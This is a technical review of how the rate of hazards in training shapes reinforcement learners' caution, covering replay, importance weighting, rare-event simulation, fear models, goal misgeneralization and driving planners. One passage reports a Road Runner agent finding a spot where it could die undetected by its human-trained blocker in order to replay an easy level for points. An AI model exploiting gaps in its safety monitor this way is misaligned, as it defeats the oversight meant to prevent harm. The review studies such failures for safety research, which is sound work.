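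With less than full correction, the learner settles on a different answer. Let v be the estimated loss from crossing after an alarm, and p the true probability of a hazard. A collision has an error of 1,000 − v, and a safe crossing has an error of v. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each alarm reading, v stops moving when the two pulls balance:

p(1,000 − v)^m = (1 − p)v^m, where m = 1 + α(1 − β)

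| Correction (α = 0.6) | Estimated loss after an alarm | Estimated loss without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 1) | 8.9 | 0.01 |
| Partial (β = 0.4) | 30 | 0.2 |
| None (β = 0) | 50 | 0.75 |

The robot stops when the estimated loss exceeds 1, so it acts correctly in all three cases, though only narrowly in the last. If α were 0.7 and β were 0, the estimated loss without an alarm would be about 1.15, and the robot would never cross. Replay can therefore produce an overly cautious policy even though nobody chose a higher hazard rate. Annealing should remove the excess, provided the learner trains long enough once β is close to 1.

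Schaul and colleagues tested the method on Atari games. It beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games when added to DQN, then a leading game-playing algorithm. They clipped all rewards and errors to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. With the robot's penalties, the same clipping would penalize a collision no more than a needless stop, so crossing after an alarm would look like the better choice. An engineer using the method for hazards has to scale the rewards down instead of clipping them.

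### Surprise, noise and missing hazards

Prioritized replay favors surprising experiences, which are not necessarily dangerous ones. If the robot sees an approaching truck and correctly predicts that crossing would be disastrous, its prediction error is close to zero and the experience gets a low priority. An unexpectedly quick delivery can get a higher priority, because priority depends on the size of the error, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

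Later work has tried to include danger directly in the priority. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car and found that its risk signal was nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes. They trained one predictor for rewards and another for risk, and made the priority a weighted sum of the two errors. The larger error gets the larger weight, but neither weight can fall below one sixth. This stops reward errors from crowding out risk errors. A danger that the car already predicts well still gets a low priority.

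Replay that prioritizes large prediction errors can also focus too much on noise. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a learner five slot machines with the same average payout but different amounts of randomness. Prioritizing by error made the learner replay the most random machine too often, because individual payouts still differed from its prediction even when it had predicted the average correctly. In a grid of rooms, the same rule concentrated replay on squares with random rewards near the start, leaving too little for the large, predictable reward at the end.

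Their alternative separates uncertainty that more data would reduce, E, from randomness that would remain however much the agent learned, A. The priority becomes

½ log(1 + E/A)

If E is 1, an experience with A = 1 gets about 70 times the priority of one with A = 100. Across 57 Atari games, this rule gave a higher median score than prioritizing by error, including when both agents used the same kind of network.

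For hazards, though, the remedy can set the priority too low. A collision after an alarm is partly noise in this sense, because even a robot that has learned the true risk of 0.9% has a prediction error of about 991 whenever a collision happens. Error-based replay would keep returning to those collisions, which helps the robot remember them but makes the correction by importance weights essential. The new rule would give them a low priority once the robot had learned the average, and it could also underrate them before that. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimate E partly from the disagreement among ten predictors, which may all predict that crossing is safe if their training has included no collisions.

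A priority rule can only replay hazards that have already occurred. If hazards occur once in 10,000 experiences, a buffer of a million experiences contains about 100 of them. If they occur once in 100 million, there is only a 1% chance that the buffer contains any.

Repeating one hazard is also a poor substitute for collecting different ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, compared the two in an artificial classification task. One network trained on ten ordinary regions and repeated examples from a single exceptional region. The other trained on ten exceptional regions and repeated examples from a single ordinary one. Both had ten exceptional examples for every 100 ordinary ones. On the nine exceptional regions that only the second network had seen, it scored 77.2% and the first 45.4%. On ordinary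 examples, the second scored 70.8% and the first 92.4%. The hazard rate was the same for both, so the difference must have come from the variety of examples, which the hazard rate doesn't measure.

### Raising the hazard rate in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can make hazards happen instead of waiting for them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, worked out how to do this without changing what the agent learns. Their rare events don't depend on the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind or a broken cable. At each step, the simulator produces a rare event with natural probability π and otherwise follows its normal dynamics. The engineers can change π to any other rate τ, and the learner corrects for the change by weighting what follows each step:

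weight = π/τ after a rare event, and (1 − π)/(1 − τ) otherwise

The algorithm also chooses τ, starting at one half. It keeps running estimates of how much rare events and normal events each contribute to the value of the current situation. It then sets τ to the rare events' share of the total, ignoring signs, and keeps τ a little away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of event continue to occur.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for a safe crossing and loses 1,000 for crossing in a hazard, and hazards occur once in 10,000 crossings. In absolute value, hazards contribute 0.1 to the average and safe crossings about 1, so τ becomes 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Each collision gets a weight of about 0.0011 and counts as a loss of 1.1, while each safe crossing counts as a gain of 1.1. The average is still 0.9, but the variance of a single crossing falls from about 100 to 0.4. Estimating the average to a given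 precision therefore takes about 250 times fewer crossings in the altered simulator than in the natural one.

Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values when the learner keeps a table with an entry for every situation. With linear function approximation, where a value is a weighted sum of features, the estimates converge to the same ones that ordinary learning reaches when hazards occur at their natural rate.

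They tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network that linked ten cities with no spare connections, so any broken link cut off part of the network. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm raised this rate to about once in 54 days, and its value estimate settled quickly. Ordinary learning eventually reached the same value, but its estimates fluctuated widely first. In a second test, on small random environments, the new method was more accurate even though ordinary learning got 2,300 times as many simulated steps.

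This method evaluates a fixed policy. It also requires engineers to know which events matter, how often they occur naturally and how to make the simulator produce them. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) relaxed some of these requirements. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy and changing the simulator's settings. The policy updates use importance weights so that the gradient still refers to the natural environment, and the changes to the settings reduce the variance of that gradient. The algorithm therefore learns which conditions are worth simulating more often, as long as engineers have given it control of the relevant settings.

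Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under certain conditions, one of which is that the altered simulator can still produce everything the natural one can. A badly chosen hazard rate slows learning but does not change where it ends up.

The main experiment used mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties became 1,000 times larger. A conventional learner improved on the normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% when the learner could observe the episode type, and to about 90% when it couldn't. Averaged over 48 runs, OFFER did much better overall than the conventional learner in both cases.

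In the second case, the car had to use one policy for both kinds of episode, so the right balance depended on how often the rare kind occurred. Rare episodes made up 90% of its training, but the weights made each one count as if the rate were still 1%. Training with frequent hazards therefore need not produce a policy suited to a world where hazards are frequent, if the weights correct for the oversampling.

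OFFER needs only a few adjustable settings, while a modern robot may face thousands of possible scenes. He and colleagues train a separate network to predict which scenes are likely to end in failure and then collect more of those. They also give the sampling distribution with the least noise, in which the probability of choosing a scene is proportional to

natural probability of the scene × size of its gradient

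If the gradient in a hazard is 1,000 times larger than elsewhere, a natural rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 9%, as in the crossing example. Predicted failure is only a rough guide to gradient size, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because some failures are unavoidable and some successes are informative near-misses. They correct for the uneven collection by resampling the stored scenes, but this correction is only approximate when the store is finite.

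In He and colleagues' tests on simulated robot arms, after 12 rounds of training, arms trained on the selected scenes failed in 2.34% of trials, against 3.36% for those trained on random scenes. In two other sets of simulated tasks, training on selected scenes raised the original policy's failure rate, from 1.87% to 2.13% in the first and from 14.4% to 16.3% in the second. Training on random scenes raised it even more in the second set, so the increases may be partly due to further training in general. They got the failure rate below its original level in both sets by keeping the old policy and switching to the new one only in scenes with a high predicted risk.

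### Four ways to sample hazards

These methods differ in how often the learner encounters hazards and in how much they correct for the change in hazard frequency. In the table, k is the factor by which resampling multiplies the odds of a hazard, and β is the exponent on the importance weights.

| Sampling | Objective the learner optimizes | Bias | Variance | Expected caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
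| Natural | Average return at the natural hazard rate | None | High, since few batches contain a hazard | Right in the long run, often too low early on |
| Oversampling, uncorrected | Average return at the training hazard rate | Odds of a hazard too high by a factor of k | Low | Too high where the evidence is ambiguous |
| Oversampling, partly corrected | Average return at a rate in between | Odds too high by a factor of k^(1−β) | Usually in between | Somewhat too high |
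| Oversampling, fully corrected | Average return at the natural hazard rate | None on average | Low if the training rate suits the task, otherwise possibly very high | Right in the long run, and sooner than with natural sampling |

In the alarm example, training at 10% hazards multiplied the odds of a hazard by 1,111, so the robot always stopped. With β = 0.5, the factor falls to 33, and the robot estimates the risk at about 23% after an alarm and 0.03% without one. Since only the first estimate is above the 0.1% threshold, the robot correctly stops only after an alarm. Both estimates are still too high, which full correction would fix.

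The table treats k as fixed, but in prioritized replay it changes as the learner's errors change the priorities, and the extra weight can differ from one hazard to the next. Dividing the odds by a single number, as Saerens and colleagues did for classifiers, therefore cannot correct the finished model.

Full correction can make learning much noisier if the hazard rate in training is too high. Suppose engineers raise the hazard rate to one half at every step of a 20-step trip, and the learner weights each whole trip by the product of its 20 step weights. Under natural conditions, 99.8% of trips contain no hazard. In the altered simulator, only about one trip in a million contains none, and that trip gets a weight of about a million. Until such a trip occurs, the learner has almost no usable information about ordinary trips. Weighting single steps, or raising the hazard rate less, avoids this.

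Full correction gives the level of caution that maximizes average return when hazards occur at their natural frequency. A designer who wants a more cautious robot can correct fully and then raise the collision penalty, which makes the extra caution explicit. Uncorrected oversampling in effect raises the penalty too, but by an amount that depends on how many hazards the engineers happened to add. Bronstein and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected sampling on real driving data, and this report covers their test with the other driving experiments.

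### When importance weights stop working

The case for full correction assumes that the learner responds to the weights, but Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that deep networks often don't. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the labels. On an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, slightly more than the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting points.

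Weighting training examples affects what a model learns when it can't fit them all. A simple model makes more of its errors on examples with low weights, but a large network can fit every example, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some to get others right. Earlier theory explains this more exactly for linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, continued training enlarges the model's parameters without limit, and the few examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary approaches the one with the widest margin on both sides, whose position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

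Real uncertainty about the outcome does not necessarily prevent this. Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, so no rule could predict every label from a picture's content. The networks memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

The alarm example is different because its input has only two values. Some crossings with an alarm end in a collision and others don't. The robot can't tell them apart, so it has to compromise between the two outcomes, and the weights keep their full effect. A camera never records exactly the same scene twice, so a network with camera input could memorise which crossings ended badly, and its weights could then lose their influence.

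Removing examples had a lasting effect, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the pictures of one class, the network assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A robot could have a similar problem if engineers add thousands of different simulated hazards to its training and weight them down to the natural rate. The effect of the weights could fade while the effect of the added hazards remains, making the robot more cautious than its designers intended even though the weighting is correct in theory.

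Adding exact copies of a hazard should act more like increasing its weight, because the copies add no new points that constrain the decision boundary. That would fit the results of Andersen and colleagues, in which duplicating examples shifted a gradient-boosting model much less than discarding examples did.

Some training choices preserve part of the effect of importance weighting. L2 regularization does so by penalizing large parameters, which stops them from growing without limit. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that with regularization, the strength of the weighting depends on a setting unrelated to how common the classes are. An engineer could change a robot's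 caution by adjusting its regularization.

Stopping training early also preserves the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton retrained BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Engineers usually stop this kind of training after three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights the model's predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore work well enough in a short training run but fail in a long one.

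Later work has supported the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal theory of why the effect diminishes, based on the decision boundary that gradient descent tends to find and on its margin. They extended the theory to cases where the network learns the importance weights along with its other parameters. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports new experiments on synthetic data and on images with unequal class sizes, where weighting again had a strong effect early in training that faded later.

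All these experiments used classifiers, so they apply most directly to a network that learns from labelled hazards or copies recorded demonstrations. A reinforcement learner has less opportunity to memorise. In the Atari set-up that Schaul and colleagues started from, the learner replayed each experience only eight times on average before discarding it, and the values it was trying to predict changed as it learned. The effect of importance weights may well last longer under those conditions, but the classification results can't establish that.

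## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a small simulated world, researchers can set how often an agent meets danger, train it for millions or billions of steps, and then test it somewhere safer or more dangerous. Agents have kept taking precautions after the danger was gone, and have returned to old mistakes once danger became rare. However, few of these experiments change only the hazard rate, so the cause of the behavior is often unclear.

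### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built Monster Gridworld, a 14 by 14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent sees the whole board. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for colliding with a monster without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. Picking up a shield earns no reward. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't reliably outrun them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

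Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. Shorter episodes made a larger share of the training dangerous, because monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but after that a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The researchers ran the training ten times for each length, set aside the best and worst runs, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

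The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Over the whole test, they picked up more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

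Chasing a shield on a board without monsters is a false alarm, since the agent gives up apples to prevent a loss that can't happen. The agent can see whether there are any monsters, so overestimating their odds doesn't explain the behaviour. The 25-step episodes almost never included a board without monsters, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" earned nearly the same reward, and training did little to favour the second. The agents ended up somewhere between the two, with some shift towards apples once the monsters were gone.

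This result may not be an effect of hazard frequency, for two reasons. First, episode length also changes other things, such as how long the agent has to benefit from a shield. A cleaner test would keep the length fixed and remove the monsters from a chosen share of episodes. Second, agents also hoard things that have nothing to do with danger. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The surplus shields may come from the same habit of collecting whatever was scarce and useful in training.

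### Forgetting dangers that the agent has learned to avoid

Too little danger produces a different failure. Agents can forget the catastrophes they have learned to avoid, as Lipton and colleagues described, and this happens even in Adventure Seeker, a game simple enough to solve by hand. The player stands on a hill and moves about a hundredth of the hill's width left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward increases with height, but the hill ends in a cliff. The solution is to go right below a certain height and left above it.

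DQN, the game-playing algorithm from the Atari experiments, quickly found a policy close to this one. As training continued, it kept switching between that policy and one that always moved right, over the cliff. The rate of falls settled at a constant level. The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Lipton and colleagues also tried methods that sampled stored failures more often, but these did no better than the ordinary DQN. They describe that comparison only briefly, so it doesn't rule out prioritized replay in general, but it suggests that oversampling old failures does not reliably solve the problem.

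In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured forgetting more directly in Pong, a video game version of table tennis. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a strip at the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a person watched every frame, blocked any move that would take the paddle there, and penalized the agent for trying. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent never reached the strip, but the researchers could still count its attempts.

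While the person was watching, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one observation in 166. This rate fell to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the strip. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and 0.3.

These attempts could have had two causes. The agent chose its actions at random, according to the probabilities in its policy, so it would occasionally take an unlikely action. Or continued learning might have been erasing what the agent had learned about the strip. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues made the agent always take its most probable action, set its learning rate to zero so that the policy stopped changing, or did both. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

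| How the agent chose its action | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while learning continued, so chance can't be the main cause. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and removing the randomness as well eliminated them, which points to forgetting. The complete elimination depends on when learning stopped, because a policy frozen while the probability was near 0.3 would have kept making attempts.

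A larger penalty did not solve the problem either. In a comparison without blocking, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty for entering the strip higher than the best return an agent could earn from the game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent still caused catastrophes at a low, steady rate. Increasing a penalty has no effect on value estimates that are no longer being updated with it.

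Growing skill can also bring an agent to a danger it has never met. In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it cuts down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With one tree left, the chance of a new one is about 9% per step, but with none left it is one in a million. At first the agent was so unskilled that there were nearly always ten trees, and every improvement in its cutting increased its reward. By the time it was good enough to cause a shortage, it had had almost no practice with one, and it cut down every tree. It learned to hold back only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never recovered, so the agent had no second chance to learn. The hazard was rare early in training because the agent was unskilled, so its early record without disasters was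 a poor guide to its later behavior.

### Remembering danger outside the policy

If a policy forgets dangers it no longer meets, something else can remember them for it. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues has its own store of examples. After a catastrophe, the agent goes back over the episode and puts the last few situations on a danger list and the earlier ones on a safe list. The number of situations that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*. The model gives each situation a danger score d between 0 and 1. The learning target for the agent's value estimate then becomes

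reward + best value estimate in the next situation − λ × d(next situation)

where λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. Old catastrophes stay on the danger list however long ago they happened. An agent that drifts back towards the cliff therefore loses reward a few steps before the edge and can turn round without falling again.

With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent in Adventure Seeker permanently stopped falling after at most 14 attempts. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short fear radius survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures. The result was less clear in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine diver past dangerous fish. The fearful agents died about as often as the ordinary ones but scored much higher. They died less often at first and later seemed to accept more deaths in return for points.

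The fear radius has to suit the task. When it was too short in Cart-Pole, the unsuccessful models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, scores of 0.1 to 0.5 often gave earlier warning, so Lipton and colleagues lengthened the radius to 20. But early in training every episode was shorter than 20 steps, so every situation went on the danger list and training broke down. They fixed this by gradually raising the fear factor over a million steps.

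A zone that is too wide also reduces reward after training. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time inside the zone. With a fear factor of λ, the penalty lowers that policy's score by at most λε per step. The policy the fearful agent prefers must score at least as well after the penalty, so its real reward is at most λε per step below the best. If ε is zero, fear doesn't reduce the reward. If λ is 40, spending even 1% of the time in the zone allows a shortfall of 0.4 per step, a large part of the maximum. In Adventure Seeker, a radius of five moves covers about a twentieth of the hill, so the agent loses little reward by avoiding it. A radius of fifty moves could put the whole upper half off limits.

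The fear model also draws half its training examples from the danger list, which makes this problem worse. If one situation in 1,000 naturally belongs on the danger list, training at 50% multiplies the odds of danger by 999, so an ambiguous situation with a true risk of 0.1% gets a score of about 50%. The fear factor then multiplies this inflated score.

An agent can learn to fear a danger without experiencing it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a small set of image sequences of dangerous behaviour to memorise, as a parent might warn a child, and penalised it when its own recent experience resembled them. Changing the threshold for triggering the fear response produced a range of avoidance that the researchers liken to anxiety disorders. Designers can therefore make an agent timid through the threshold they choose,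 even if its own training contained no disasters.

Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker that also acts as an external memory, and it can't forget because it stops learning. In Pong, it needed only 120 examples of catastrophes. It then blocked every catastrophe for several other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the hazardous strip. To avoid missing hazards, the researchers started with a very low alarm threshold and planned to raise it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

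Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player, was harder because there were more ways to die. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where it could let the coyote catch it without setting off the blocker. Dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level and earn extra points. The blocker had probably not seen anything like that corner in training. Correcting errors in the blocker's training labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate for an agent with no oversight was 0.005.

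The hazard rate also determines how long such a memory takes to build. A person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and with one catastrophe in every 166 observations, collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that the same job would have taken 110 days with an agent that was already careful and attempted a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations, so it may be better to collect the examples from a reckless agent.

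### When rare hazards make an agent stop moving

Agents trained where danger is rare don't always become reckless. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) designed LavaGrid, a task in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10. About 94% of episodes have no lava. In the others, stepping on lava brings a penalty of 1,000 and ends the episode. The agent can't see the lava, but it receives a code that identifies the layout, so it could learn to cross freely whenever the code identifies a grid without lava.

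Agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with no special provision for safety, mostly learned not to move, although they found the best policy in some of the five runs. Agents trained with two versions of a method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes almost never moved either. Only PPO with a "shield" reliably found the best policy. The shield is a table of every action that has led to lava, with the layout and position in which the agent took it, and it prevents the agent from taking that action there again.

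Shperberg and colleagues conjecture that an agent trained with ordinary PPO is heavily penalised several times for the same mistake and learns to avoid moving. The shielded agent is penalised only once for each mistake, so its other experience of moving is mostly good. Once an agent has stopped moving, it also gets no further evidence that most grids are safe, which is the hot stove effect that Denrell analysed. In Pong, by contrast, avoiding the strip hardly hindered the agent, and it went on playing and updating its policy for millions of frames. Whether an agent becomes too cautious or forgets the hazard may therefore depend on whether it can avoid the hazard and still carry on with its task.

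The main experiment kept the lava rate and the penalty fixed, so it can't show how much either contributed. In a second version, with three possible goals and a 0.5% chance of lava on every tile, every method except the shield learned to stay put. The shield also had the advantage that the environment identified the exact action at fault after each mistake. Real agents seldom get this information, and after a road accident, for example, finding the action at fault can take an investigation.

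### How many informative cases are enough?

Monster Gridworld did not show how many boards without monsters the agents would have needed. Two studies have varied the frequency of informative cases over a wide range, but neither varied the frequency of hazards. The informative cases were levels that distinguish the intended goal from a similar wrong one, and an agent that chose wrongly missed a reward but suffered no large loss.

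Langosco and colleagues studied CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and larger percentages reduced it further. Because an agent can hit a coin by accident, the researchers also measured how often it would collect an invisible one. Agents trained only with the coin at the end collected a visible, moved coin only somewhat more often than that.

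Small variations in the reward's position during training can be enough to teach an agent to find it elsewhere, but not in every game. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, an agent trained with the coin at varying points in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

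In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With levels drawn at random, the mouse needed about 10% of them to learn to go to the cheese rather than the corner where the cheese usually lay, and about 10% in a task with keys and chests. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese rather than the dish, so the sufficient share evidently varies by task.

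Training can fail to correct an error that occurs in only a small share of levels. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal in a share α of levels loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore leave the error in place whenever α is no larger than ε. For a hazard that causes a loss 1,000 times as large, the average loss would be up to 1,000α, so a much lower frequency should be enough to make the error matter. But this holds only if the learner meets the hazard, remembers it, and doesn't respond by giving up the task altogether.

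The study also tested whether regret-based training methods can find the rare levels by themselves. *Regret* is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. For an agent that heads for the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. The methods store high-regret levels and train the agent on them. This resembles prioritized replay, but the methods select whole levels rather than single experiences, and rank them by regret.

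In most of the tests, this selection made the distinguishing levels several times more common than random sampling would have. When 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal, while agents trained with random sampling did not. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and used a solver to calculate the best possible return, performed well whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. The weaker versions failed when these levels were very rare, because they couldn't store a level they had never drawn.

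They also depended on a good estimate of regret. Without the solver, a method has to estimate regret from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the task with keys and chests, the agent was unlikely to do well on the rare levels by chance, so the estimate of their regret was too low. One of the regret-based methods did worse on this task than random sampling.

The same weakness would matter for real hazards, because a solvable hazard that the agent has never survived has the same estimated regret as a hopeless one. The method might then neglect the cases where training could prevent the most harm. Choosing levels by regret does still avoid hazards that no policy could survive, since no policy could have done better, whereas choosing levels by lowest return would waste training on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on low returns can leave the wrong goal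 in place when some levels offer little return to any policy.

### Training for the worst 0.1% of losses

An agent that has learned the right goal can still handle its worst cases badly. One remedy is to train it to minimise CVaR, the average loss over the worst outcomes, but few training examples have such outcomes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) compares two ways of estimating CVaR for the worst 0.1% of losses in a simulated financial market.

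The agent acts for a seller who has promised to pay the amount by which a share price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100, and about one simulated path in 40 contains a sudden jump, usually upwards. The agent adjusts its holding of the share every day so that its gains will offset the payment. The hedging error is the loss that remains at the end.

The direct method averages the worst 0.1% of losses in the sample. With 50,000 training paths, that is only 50 of them. The alternative uses *extreme-value theory*, which estimates the far end of a distribution from less extreme values. It picks a lower threshold u, fits a standard curve to the amounts by which losses exceed u, and extrapolates:

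CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Here σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ describes how slowly large losses become rarer. The ratio s is the share of losses above u divided by 0.1%. If 1% of losses exceed u, then s is 10, and with σ = 10 and ξ = 0.4 the estimate is about u + 80. This estimate uses ten times as many losses as the direct method. If the curve doesn't fit the data at any threshold, the algorithm uses the direct estimate instead.

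Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained the same kind of network with each method, then tested the trained networks on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme paths, where the payment due was among the largest 0.1%. Positive errors are losses.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, direct | Ordinary paths, extrapolated | Extreme paths, direct | Extreme paths, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
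| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two agents performed almost identically on ordinary paths, but extrapolation reduced the average loss on extreme paths by 43%. This was a reduction of about 7.5 per extreme path. Because only one path in 1,000 was extreme, the overall average changed by less than 0.01, too little to notice in an evaluation based on average performance.

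The researchers then repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths. The extrapolating agent did better on extreme paths every time, but neither agent improved systematically as the number of paths grew. All the paths came from the same market, so the largest training set had about eight times as many extreme paths as the smallest, at the same hazard rate. Within this range, how the training objective used extreme paths mattered more than how many there were. The experiment did not test the effect of a larger share of extreme paths in the training set.

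Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result on extreme paths does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. Extrapolation also assumes that the worst losses follow the same pattern as moderately bad ones. That is plausible for price jumps of different sizes, but near-misses with cars at a junction might be a poor guide to the danger from a falling tree.

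## Experiments on driving systems

Researchers can't control how often hazards occur in real traffic, but they can choose which recordings a planner learns from and add dangerous vehicles to simulations. Both methods have reduced collisions, but taking them too far has also caused problems, more often clumsy driving than timid driving.

### Training on the hardest tenth of the road

In 2022, Bronstein and colleagues tested whether a planner drives better if it trains mostly on difficult situations. They split more than 14,000 hours of driving by Waymo's fleet into over 5 million ten-second segments. A difficulty model scored each segment by predicting how likely a planner was to cause a collision or near-miss. The model had learned from simulations of several earlier planners, on recordings more than six months older, so its scores did not depend on the new planner's mistakes. They then sorted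 the segments by score into ten buckets of equal size, with average scores ranging from 0.013 in the easiest bucket to 0.573 in the hardest.

The new planner learned by imitation. Part of its training was behaviour cloning. In the other part, a second network learned to tell the planner's driving from the expert's, while the planner learned to fool it. Neither part penalised collisions.

For the main test, Bronstein and colleagues drew 20,000 other stretches at random, which kept the natural mix of easy and hard driving. The planner drove each one 16 times in simulation while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

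| Training data | Stretches with a collision | Route progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 78.0% |
| Geometric schedule | 1.25% | 80.5% |

A rate of 1.50% means about one collision every 11 minutes, so this research planner was nowhere near fit for the road. Training on all the data instead of a random tenth only lowered the rate to 1.46% of stretches. Evidently, the planner could learn little more from the extra ordinary driving.

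The planner trained on the easiest tenth drove recklessly, colliding almost three times as often as the one trained on random data while making slightly more progress. It also strayed from its route less often than any other planner in the table. Bronstein and colleagues think this is because the easiest bucket consists mainly of situations such as one-lane roads with nobody else on them. The planner had learned to follow a road but not to deal with other road users.

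Training on the hardest tenth of examples reduced collisions by 18%, but it also reduced progress by about three percentage points. The geometric schedule reduced collisions by nearly as much, and progress fell by only 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance. This schedule starts by sampling all ten buckets equally and gradually shifts towards sampling each in proportion to its average difficulty score. By the end of training, about 35% of the examples come from the hardest bucket and about 1% from the easiest.

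### What the planners lost on easy roads

On the hardest test stretches, the planner trained only on the hardest bucket collided much less often than the planner trained on random data. On easier stretches it did no better, and in some respects worse. There it mainly left the route or drove off the road. These are failures of skill, since an overly cautious planner would have stopped or slowed down. A planner trained with 57% of its examples from the hardest bucket and only 7% from the easiest four had the same weakness. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that easy driving had become too rare in the training data.

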